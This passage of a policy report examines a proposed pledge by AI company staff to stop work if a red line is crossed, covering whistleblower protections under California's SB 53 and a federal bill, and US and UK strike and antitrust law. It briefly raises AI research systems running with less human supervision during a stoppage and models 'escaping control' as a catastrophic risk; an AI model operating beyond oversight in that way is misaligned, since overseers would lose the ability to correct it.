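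A stoppage might also influence governments, since officials can see that the participants are giving something up. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation from OpenAI. The Irish Times reported that Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations and that Congressman Ro Khanna wanted a new AI regulator. But Coxon's sacrifice probably explains only some of this attention. His posts already had more than 115 million views when Axios revealed that he had left before his shares vested, and the Hugging Face hack had made people more willing to listen. Two hundred researchers giving up a month's pay would probably make news too, though the public might have less sympathy for people with such high salaries.

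### When AI does the research

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed, so the figure is only a rough guide. But the increase is consistent with the company's disclosure in June, according to Axios, that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

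The possible automation of AI research is a good reason for workers to organise soon. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027, while Lovely expects full automation of AI research to take longer than the most enthusiastic forecasters do. If organisers take two years to collect 150 names, losing the people who signed may no longer matter much.

The same trend may make some workers doubt that a pledge is worth signing. Many people would like to set the red line at AI that can do AI research without human help. But a company with such a system could keep making progress during a stoppage, so workers would lose their leverage just when they were supposed to use it. They would have to set the red line well before full automation.

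Automation could increase workers' leverage for a while before destroying it. Suppose AI systems do three-quarters of the tasks in a research project, but people still have to choose the experiments and check the results. If those people stop work, the whole project may stall, including the parts that AI could have done. Each remaining researcher can then delay more work by stopping than they could before automation.

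The company might respond to a stoppage by letting its AI systems continue with less supervision, in which case the stoppage would have created a danger of its own. A pledge should exempt staff who monitor or secure running systems, and the signatories could ask the company to suspend any automated research they normally supervise. The company might refuse, but the exempt staff could at least see what it was doing.

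### Resign, or stay and organise?

Some of the workers most worried about AI would rather leave than join a pledge. Coxon, who had worked on the early stage of training that gives models most of their knowledge, said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which staff could do without resigning.

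Critics complained that Coxon had been too vague. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no private information about the companies' practices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's benefits and risks and built its models with extensive safeguards, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but under the plan Amodei published that week, Anthropic would keep building more capable models.

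Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published an essay against what he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy in which worried employees quit whether or not anyone else stops. As thezvi summarises the case in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that one will happen. Without a pause, he thinks humanity's chances depend heavily on having safety-minded people inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and there would be none left if they all resigned.

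thezvi argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He thinks public resignations make a pause more likely, and that a moderate number of them would probably help even without a pause. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most safety work at AI companies either helps them build larger models or gives them an excuse to, while neglecting the hardest problems. In contrast, Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he joined the company to help design Claude's character, after years of studying AI risk for a charitable funder.

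The right choice depends a lot on a person's work. The case for leaving is strongest for researchers who make models more capable, because they add directly to the danger they fear. Alexander's argument applies better to safety researchers, who may be reducing that danger. This is a problem for a pledge, because a stoppage needs capability researchers most. Coxon, who left Anthropic, was the kind of person a pledge there would have needed.

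A pledge gives worried employees a reason to stay a little longer, but it also limits how long they can use that reason. Without a pledge, an employee can always tell herself that she will do more good by waiting another month. If she signs, she names an event that will make her stop. She can still resign if her colleagues do not join her, and by then she will know that staying did not work. But someone who thinks every month of capability work is seriously wrong should not wait for 149 other signatures before giving it up.

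### Should unelected staff be able to stop a company?

Some workers may agree with the red line but think that staff have no right to enforce it. Executives answer to a board and governments answer to voters, but nobody elected the well-paid engineers who would sign a pledge. Wiblin criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill partly because it would have left a decision about everyone's lives to a few people at one company, one cabinet member and one judge. A vote of the company's researchers would involve more people, but they would hardly represent the public.

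Supporters can reply that signatories would only be refusing to do certain work themselves, not giving anyone orders, and that the company could carry on without them. The claim that researchers are nearly irreplaceable weakens this reply, because if the company cannot manage without them, their refusal works much like a veto.

A better answer to the objection about unelected power is that it also applies to the present arrangement. If staff do nothing, a few unelected executives will decide whether to release the model, while under pressure from investors and competitors. This does not show that staff would judge better, but it does make their demand for an independent check more reasonable.

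The design of the pledge can answer many of the remaining objections. If signatories copy the red line from the company's own framework, they are asking management to keep its word. Ending the stoppage after 30 days would let them delay a release but not ban it. They could also agree to defer to any public regulator that has the power to halt a release, has examined the model, and has allowed its release. Staff who expect regulators to be weak or politically motivated may resist that clause, but without it they would be claiming the right to overrule a government.

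In 2023, OpenAI staff overruled a board whose job was to oversee the company's leaders on behalf of a non-profit mission. This is a good reason to keep a safety pledge narrow, because workers who can stop a company for safety can also stop it for other reasons. A short public text that names one red line gives them much less room to do that than a general agreement to strike whenever most of them are angry.

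## What can whistleblowing add to a pledge?

Signatories cannot act on a breach they do not know about, and often only a few employees see the evidence. Whistleblowers could bring that evidence to the signatories. But US law mainly protects people who take their evidence to a government body or a manager, and neither has to tell the signatories.

Suppose five employees see test results that show a breach, and each has a 10% chance of reporting them. If they decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them does. If a promise to report raised each person's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 83%. Real colleagues would influence one another, and each might wait for someone else to go first, though a promise makes waiting harder to excuse.

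### The Right to Warn letter

Some AI workers have had to choose between their money and their freedom to speak. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. His refusal put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little help.

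Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

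Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with shares that a person has already earned.
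2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The second principle would be especially useful for a pledge. If a company agreed to treat the pledge's panel as the independent organisation, an employee could send the panel evidence without breaking her contract.

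### What companies have changed

Companies have moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discouraged people from publicly raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind was slower, as the contract Sofia Liguori published in 2026 showed.

Companies have made partial progress on the second principle. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had set up an anonymous integrity hotline by the time of the letter. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff anonymously tell its Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches. These channels help correct honest mistakes, but an employee who thinks senior managers have approved a breach may not want to report it internally.

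OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows a weakness in the third principle. The principle has an exception for trade secrets, so a company that had adopted it could still have accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information, as OpenAI did. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals expose the dangers of self-policing. His job is to help AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but staff do need protection that their employer cannot interpret for itself.

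### Who can report what in California?

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets them report either of two things:

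- that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- that the developer has broken the law's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and honest statements about risk

Covered employees can take a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

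The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The developer's model must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count, so an engineer who objected to a legal military use of her company's model could not rely on this part of the law.

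A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

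This burden of proof matters because outsiders can seldom tell why a company dismissed someone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. SB 53 would probably not have shifted the burden of proof in her case, because her reported concerns did not involve a catastrophic risk.

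Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with giving employees a secure way to report and reminding them of their rights. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection. A researcher who trains models may not be a covered employee, even though organisers of a stoppage would particularly want her to join. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place, still protects her if she reports illegal conduct.

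### The federal bill and other laws

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect more people, covering current and former employees and contractors whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

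The bill would protect workers who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company who can deal with the problem. A worker who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, with interest and legal costs. A researcher earning $600,000 a year who spent a year out of work would receive at least $1.2 million. The bill does not mention unvested shares, so she would have to claim those as part of her compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

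Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 supporting groups. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

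Until then, a worker's rights depend heavily on which state she works in. Most states protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, because its general whistleblower law also covers dangers to the public. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers more legal duties, and staff could report breaches under the general law.

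The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, it can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities did not act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If the employer then punishes the whistleblower, it has to prove that it had another reason.

### When a company breaks a promise but not the law

The Right to Warn signatories worried that a company could do something dangerous without breaking the law. SB 53 partly fixes this for large developers by requiring them to follow their own published safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

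The law protects covered employees who report a breach they have reasonable cause to believe occurred, even if they turn out to be wrong. For example, a covered employee who reasonably agreed with OpenAI's critics in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could have reported the company and remained protected even if a court later accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

Several kinds of broken promise still fall outside the law. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who thought Anthropic was wrong to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 would therefore have had no obvious violation to report. The law may not cover public promises made outside the framework either. Staff might be unable to point to any broken rule if OpenAI abandoned Altman's commitment to give outside evaluators more access, or if a company crossed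 a red line that the signatories wrote themselves.

The federal bill would help in some of these cases, since a worker could report a serious danger without identifying a broken rule, but it would not cover a broken promise that created no such danger.

Congress could also widen the gap. Representative Lori Trahan's office said that a federal package she co-wrote would move the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress removed the duty to follow a published framework without an equivalent replacement, breaking the framework could become legal again. By November, Trahan was reworking the package's safety bill to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft that Anthropic had circulated would go much further, and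 Wiblin writes that it would undo most of the three states' laws.

### One employee, four possible disclosures

Suppose a signatory in the report's first example runs the company's tests for biological weapons risk at its California office. She sees the results in March and learns that the company plans to release the model in April without the outside testing its framework promises.

She could tell the California attorney general immediately. The company has not yet broken its promise, so she would have to report the danger instead, and SB 53 lists help with a biological weapon as one of its risks. A product engineer who heard about the same results would not be a covered employee. The general law protects reports of violations, so he might have to wait until the release, when his report could no longer prevent it.

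Even a protected report might not delay the model. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine but not order a company to hold a model back, and $1 million is very little to a company that may soon be worth $1 trillion. Other signatories might never hear about the report, because the law exempts it from public records requests. The attorney general's first annual summary of such reports is due from January 2027, and it will be anonymised.

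The pledge's panel could respond faster, but the researcher has no whistleblower protection if she sends it the results. The company could treat this as a leak, dismiss her and perhaps sue her. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR.

Posting the results in a group chat for the other signatories is risky for the same reason. SB 53 protects a report to a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, and few of the other 199 could do either. US labour law protects some conversations among colleagues about their working conditions, but that protection may not cover sharing confidential test results.

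SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper, and the federal bill would not either. A reporter might keep her name secret, but so few people saw the results that the company could probably work out who had talked.

The protection for each disclosure would be as follows:

| Recipient | The tester, under SB 53 | The engineer, under California's general law | Either of them, if the federal bill passes |
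|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general or a federal agency | Yes, for a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Yes, for a breach of the law | Yes, for a serious danger or a breach of federal law |
| A manager with authority over the employee | Yes, on the same grounds | Yes, for a breach of the law | Yes, on the same grounds |
| The pledge's panel | No | No | No |
| Fellow signatories | Only a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Only a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Only a colleague who can investigate or deal with the problem |
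| The press | No | No | No |

She can still alert her colleagues without revealing anything secret. Once the company announces the release date, everybody can see that no outside tester has published a finding. She could ask about this at a staff meeting, or ask nine other signatories, who need not have seen the test results, to join her in referring the release to the panel. If the company planned to use the model only internally, she would have no announcement to point to, and a protected report might be her only safe option.

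### Where an employee can get help

A worried employee should speak to a lawyer before she copies a document or contacts a journalist. Several non-profit organisations help with this. Psst, which supports whistleblowers in technology companies, runs an encrypted "digital safe" where people can deposit information. If several people report the same problem, Psst can help them come forward together. The safe works much like the information escrow that would hold the names on a pledge.

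The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, offers a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without giving them confidential information. The tester in the example could ask what score on a general virology test would worry a biosecurity specialist. The answer would help her decide whether her belief was reasonable, as the law requires. But an expert who has not seen the model cannot tell her whether the company crossed the red line.

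### Could a pledge include both promises?

A promise to disclose doesn't need a quota of signers, because one person with good evidence can make a useful report, whereas one person who stops work achieves very little. The duty to report can therefore apply from the day a worker signs. It can also apply to a reasonable suspicion, because investigators will check the facts before acting, whereas a stoppage over a mistaken suspicion would cost 200 people a month's pay.

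The two promises also carry different legal risks. Under SB 53, a developer cannot use a contract to stop covered employees from making protected reports. A promise to send secrets to colleagues or journalists lacks that protection, and the company could use it to portray every signatory as a future leaker. California and New York protect employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. That may cover one person who turns down a task, but probably not 200 people who stop all capability work for a month. Whether they are protected as a group depends on labour law.

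A pledge could include both promises if it kept the duty to disclose within legal limits:

> A signatory who has good reason to believe that the company has crossed the red line, or is about to, reports this within seven days through a legally protected channel, either a public authority or a company official. This duty applies from the day she signs, however many others have signed. The pledge does not ask anyone to give confidential information to the panel, other signatories or the press. Before every major release, the panel asks the company whether the model meets the definition in Annex A and which outside tester has checked its safeguards, and publishes the questions and any answers. Signatories stop work only when the pledge has met its quota and the panels have confirmed a breach.

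The seven days give an employee time to find a lawyer. Some people will still be too frightened to report, especially if their visa depends on their job. The pledge could let them use the company's anonymous channel instead.

The third clause gives the panel a way to learn about a breach without a leak. Because the panel asks the same questions before every release, management cannot infer from them that somebody has talked. An untrue answer would also give employees something to report. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the company told the panel that its model fell below the framework's threshold when the tests showed otherwise, the tester or the engineer could take the test results to the attorney general.

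The company might refuse to answer, and it would be within its rights because the panel has no legal authority. But signatories would then know before the release to look more closely.

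## Does labour law protect a strike over AI safety?

US law probably protects AI workers who strike so that colleagues can report dangers without losing their jobs. It probably doesn't protect those who strike only to stop a dangerous model, although such a strike would not be a crime. In the UK, strikers need a union and a ballot to have much protection. There seems to be no ruling in either country on a strike over the risks of AI, so these are predictions based on cases about other disputes, including ones over cold workshops, overheated nursing homes and a football broadcast.

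### The case for an informal group

Astral Codex Ten makes three optimistic claims about the law. The first is that AI workers can manage without a recognised union, and could call their group a "Research Council" if "union" sounded too hostile. The second is that many safety demands, including whistleblower protections, audits and the staffing of safety teams, are also workplace demands. The third is that workers' groups at rival companies could make deals with each other under less antitrust scrutiny than their employers would face.

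US labour law can protect employees who strike without a union. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on private-sector organising, lets employees act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not fire seven workers without a union who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, still relies on that case in *NLRA and the Right to Strike*. The Court also said it did not matter whether walking out was reasonable. That would help researchers whose managers think their fears are exaggerated, provided that those fears concern working conditions.

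The workers do have to act together to be protected. During the pandemic, a nurse refused to work a shift because staff had to share isolation gowns. An NLRB document concluded that the refusal was not concerted activity, partly because the nurse's letter to the employer mentioned only personal disgust and fear for the nurse's own family. A researcher who refused a task alone might have the same problem, but a pledge with 150 signatures would not.

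An informal group may also be freer to strike than a recognised union. US union contracts often include a promise not to strike during their term, and the Board does not protect most strikes that break it.

The "Research Council" needs more care, because it could well be illegal if executives liked the idea and set it up themselves. The Act's definition of a labour organisation, reproduced in govinfo's *National Labor Relations Act* (2025), covers an organisation "of any kind" in which employees take part and which deals with employers over matters such as grievances or working conditions. The Act forbids employers to control or fund such organisations.

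### Who the law leaves out

Section 7 does not protect supervisors. The *National Labor Relations Act* defines a supervisor as anyone with authority to take any of a dozen actions toward other employees, such as hiring, promoting, assigning, rewarding or disciplining them, or to effectively recommend such an action. The person must use independent judgement and act in the employer's interest. A team lead who explains technical tasks to colleagues may still count as an ordinary employee, but one whose recommendations decide their bonuses is probably a supervisor.

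The Supreme Court has also excluded managers from the law's protection, meaning people who set the employer's policies or put them into effect with real discretion. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it ruled that a university's professors were managers because they largely controlled its academic policy. An AI company could make the same argument about researchers who decide what its next model will be. The argument would be weaker for a researcher who only chooses how to run her own experiments, but no court has decided which researchers at an AI company count as managers.

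A company can generally fire a supervisor for joining a strike that would be lawful for everyone else. The signatories whose absence would hurt the company most may therefore be the easiest to dismiss, and organisers should warn team leads of this risk before they sign.

### When is public safety a working condition?

In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), employees of a paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a minimum wage increase. The company objected that it had no control over such matters. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, reasoning that workers often improve their position through politics as well as through their employer. But it added that some causes have so little to do with employees' interests as employees that the Act does not cover them. It also suggested in a footnote that a strike over something the employer cannot control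 might deserve less protection than handing out leaflets.

The Board's 2004 *Orchard Park* ruling shows how narrowly it can read this protection. Boggs's *Orchard Park Health Care Center* describes a New York nursing home without air conditioning, where four residents went to hospital with dehydration during a heat wave. Several nurses discussed the heat, and two decided to call a state hotline for patient care. The home suspended both and later discharged one.

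In *Waters of Orchard Park*, a judge found that the nurses' call involved a working condition, because a notice at the home told staff they had to report poor care. The NLRB agreed that the nurses had acted together but ruled against them, because they had called about the patients' welfare and not about their own conditions. The nurses had been working in the same heat as the patients. If they had complained about that too, their case would have been much more like that of the workers who walked out of the cold machine shop in 1962.

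This precedent is awkward for AI workers. The people endangered by a biological weapon are mostly strangers, as the patients were to some extent, and a company policy telling staff to report breaches might not make public safety a working condition. Astral Codex Ten accepts part of this problem in a footnote, which says that a catastrophe would also ruin AI companies' offices but that the law probably would not count this as harm to working conditions.

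Nurses have had more success winning protection when the danger to patients came from their own workload. Understaffing makes care worse, but it also makes each nurse's shift harder. In a 1979 case about Misericordia Hospital in New York, the Board protected a nurse who had helped write a critical report on matters including staffing.

Workers also have to connect their public statements to a dispute with their employer. In 1953, the Supreme Court let a television company fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Researchers who published a letter saying only that their company's model was dangerous would take a similar risk.

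The Board's interpretation can change. OnLabor's *September 1, 2023* (2023) reported that the Board had just broadened what counts as concerted activity for mutual aid, reversing a decision from 2019. A pledge might have to last through several such reversals.

### Five demands, from safest to riskiest

These cases suggest the following order for a complete strike by employees who are not supervisors:

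| Demand | Connection to the strikers' own jobs | Likely protection in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for whistleblowers | Direct, since the company could discipline any of them | Strong |
| More staff for the safety team | Workload and job security, at least for that team | Fairly strong |
| Outside audits before release | Slight, unless the audits also cover how staff are treated | Uncertain |
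| A halt to one training run | None, unless the run threatens their jobs or their own safety | Weak |
| An industry-wide pause | None that their own employer could settle | Very weak |

Astral Codex Ten is probably too confident about audits. An auditor who checks a model for the public's benefit resembles the inspector the nurses wanted to summon. A demand that staff be allowed to speak freely to auditors, without their manager in the room, has a better chance of legal protection because it concerns discipline.

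The essay argues that a strike against training AI that can improve itself could be a strike to save jobs, because such AI would also replace AI researchers. Workers have long struck over job losses, and the argument might succeed if the company had written in its own plans that the new model would take over the strikers' work. It would be much less convincing if the signatories had mentioned only biological weapons in their pledge and first raised job security after being fired.

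A strike for an industry-wide pause probably has the weakest claim to legal protection, because no single employer can grant the pause. A petition to Congress for the same pause would be safer, particularly if it explained how the pause would affect the signatories' jobs. The May 2026 proposal, under which researchers would stop once enough peers had signed, has the further weakness that the signatories would ask nothing of their employers, so it is hard to see what working condition they could say was in dispute.

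Organisers could improve their legal position by turning the red line into a term of employment. They could demand that the company never require an employee to work on a model released without the promised testing, rather than demand that it halt the model. This demand would concern the employees' own work, although the Board might still decide that its real aim was safety.

If the demand fails this test, the strikers lose their protection against dismissal (NLRB, *Right to strike and picket*), but they have not broken the law. Federal courts can rarely ban a strike that arises from a labour dispute, and the U.S. Code (2018) bars courts from using the labour statute to force an individual to work without her consent. However, the president can ask a court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days if it affects a substantial part of an industry and threatens national health or safety. A government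 that regarded AI as vital to national security might try this.

### Stopping some work, or stopping twice

The researchers in the report's first example refuse capability work but stay in their jobs. This is legally much riskier than a full strike, even though it feels more moderate. *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, explains that courts have excluded many "partial" and "intermittent" stoppages from the protected right to strike. The usual reason is that an employee may not draw her salary while deciding which duties to perform, even though she may withhold her labour altogether.

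In *Vencare Ancillary Serv., Inc. v. NLRB* (2003), a US appeals court ruled that five therapists had held an unprotected partial strike when they refused to see patients but went back to their office to do paperwork. Their manager had warned them that the refusal, unlike their written grievance, could cost them their jobs. A researcher who declines to train a new model and spends the day on safety evaluations instead is in much the same position. Engineers at Google DeepMind considered a similar tactic, quietly avoiding work on core products, but UK law would apply to them.

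Repeated strikes are risky too. The Board does not protect workers who plan "to strike, return to work, and strike again". JD Supra's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal* gives the employer's argument that by the time a company has found cover for a sudden strike, the strikers are back and have lost little pay. In a proposal that did not have the force of law, the NLRB General Counsel (2016), the agency's chief prosecutor, called for protecting repeated strikes if the workers stopped work completely, told the employer why, and did not strike so briefly and often that it amounted to a slowdown.

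An earlier clause in this report called for a one-day stoppage, followed the next morning by a 30-day one if enough people took part. Since nobody returns to work in between, the two should count as a single strike. Holding the one-day stoppage earlier, when the first panel reports, would leave a gap between them and add some risk of losing legal protection. Two stoppages are probably too few to lose it, but a pledge that planned a new one every month would run a greater risk.

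The Act can protect even a badly timed walkout. In *Bethany Medical Center*, employees of a hospital's heart catheterisation laboratory refused to perform scheduled procedures, and then refused to return for an emergency patient with chest pains. The NLRB rejected the hospital's argument that they had forfeited the Act's protection, noting that employees may strike without prior notice. But strikers must take reasonable precautions against sudden, serious damage to the employer's property. Researchers who walked out while their AI agents were running unattended could fail that test, as well as putting other people in danger.

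A clause that took account of these rules might say:

> Signatories ask the company to agree not to require anyone to work on a model that has crossed the red line, or discipline anyone for reporting a breach. If the second panel confirms a breach and the company refuses these terms, signatories stop all work for 30 days or until it agrees. Before leaving, they hand over or safely shut down any system they are running. When the stoppage ends, they offer unconditionally to return to work. Supervisors and executives do not sign this version.

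The clause asks signatories to give up their safety work for a month too. Some will find that perverse and may prefer to refuse only capability work and accept the risk of dismissal. The company could also accept the first demand, which would let signatories stay out of the work, then move a few volunteers onto the release and carry on.

### Losing a job without being fired

Even a protected striker can lose her job for a while. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), US employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. Astral Codex Ten describes this as replacing strikers and then firing them because their jobs are filled. Legally, the strikers remain employees and go on a preferential hiring list, but the difference may matter little to a researcher who has no salary and no return date.

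An employer cannot replace strikers purely to punish them. *A win for workers who dare to stand up*, a partisan account by the law firm WRR Law, describes a company that replaced strikers because it expected the new employees to work through any future strike. The company's lawyer also said it wanted to teach the strikers and their union a lesson. Six years later, the Board held that this motive was illegal.

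AI companies might be able to replace strikers with AI instead of other workers. OnLabor has published an argument that automating strikers' jobs should be illegal in some circumstances, but this is a proposal for how the law should develop. A strike at a company whose models already write most of its code could become an early test of it.

Workers have more protection when they strike over an unfair labour practice, meaning an employer's breach of the Act. The employer cannot fire or permanently replace them, and must take them back even if it has to dismiss the people it hired in their place. In September 2026, about 14,000 security guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies authorised a strike of this kind, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards work for contractors such as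 Allied Universal.

Under this rule, if a company illegally fired someone for organising, colleagues who struck in protest would have the stronger protection, even if they were also angry about a model. A pledge's clause promising to strike over the dismissal of a signatory may therefore be easier to defend than its clause about the red line. But the dismissal has to be illegal, and the Board may take years to decide whether it was.

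Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act does not cover a walkout over harm that an AI model might later cause outside the workplace, such as helping someone build a weapon. The section says that employees who stop work in good faith "because of abnormally dangerous conditions for work" are not on strike. Under it, a walkout over a defective ventilation system in a spray-painting shop did not violate a no-strike clause. But the danger must be at the place of employment, and in *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974) the Supreme Court required objective evidence of it.

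### Can workers at rival companies act together?

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, so AI companies could face legal action for agreeing not to build a certain kind of model. Astral Codex Ten suggests a deal intended to avoid this, in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree that each group would be ready to strike against its own employer.

Workers have an exemption from antitrust law, without which many ordinary strikes would look like conspiracies to restrict supply. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not a commodity, and *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) established that a union does not violate antitrust law when it pursues its own interests and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement.

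The limit on combining with outsiders matters most here. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), New York electricians joined local manufacturers and contractors to keep other companies' equipment out of the city. The union could have struck alone to protect its members' jobs, but it lost its antitrust exemption by helping businesses control a market. Astral Codex Ten concedes that its plan might be harder to defend if it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives. Executives helped promote "Pacing the Frontier", and organisers of a joint pledge should decline such help.

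The other limit concerns the workers' demands. Staff at two companies who jointly demanded better protection for whistleblowers would have a strong legal case. If they demanded that neither company build a particular model, a court might decide that they were restricting competition between products and that the dispute had little to do with their employment. A general interest in the survival of humanity may not count as self-interest under *Hutcheson*.

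If the exemption does not apply, good intentions are unlikely to protect workers. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who regularly defended poor people in Washington, DC, refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued, plausibly, that higher fees would improve their clients' defence. The city gave in after about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices and that the political side of their protest did not excuse it.

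AI researchers could distinguish their case from the lawyers' because they are employees, whereas the lawyers ran their own practices. They could also point out that the lawyers wanted more money for themselves, if their own pledge makes no demand about pay. The Court had earlier protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because its organisers wanted equal treatment, not a commercial advantage. A safety pledge with no pay demand falls somewhere between the two cases, probably nearer to the boycott if it is directed at the government. The outcome is much less certain if it is directed at the companies.

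Astral Codex Ten favours taking on legally borderline cases because, on its forecast, human-level AI might arrive before a lawsuit ends, and any penalties would probably be weak. This understates the risk from antitrust law, which lets private plaintiffs claim three times their losses. A customer who had lost an expensive product could sue the signatories personally. Anyone planning a pledge across companies should hire an antitrust lawyer before collecting signatures.

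### Strikes in the UK

In the UK, by contrast, a striker breaks her contract of employment, and a union that calls a strike is encouraging people to break theirs. Parliament protects the union from being sued only if the union acts over a trade dispute and follows the ballot rules. Workers who strike without a union's backing generally cannot claim unfair dismissal if they are fired while taking part, and two employees who simply called themselves a union would get very little protection.

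A trade dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as employment terms, dismissal, discipline or the allocation of work. In 1977, a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term letting staff refuse to work on such broadcasts.

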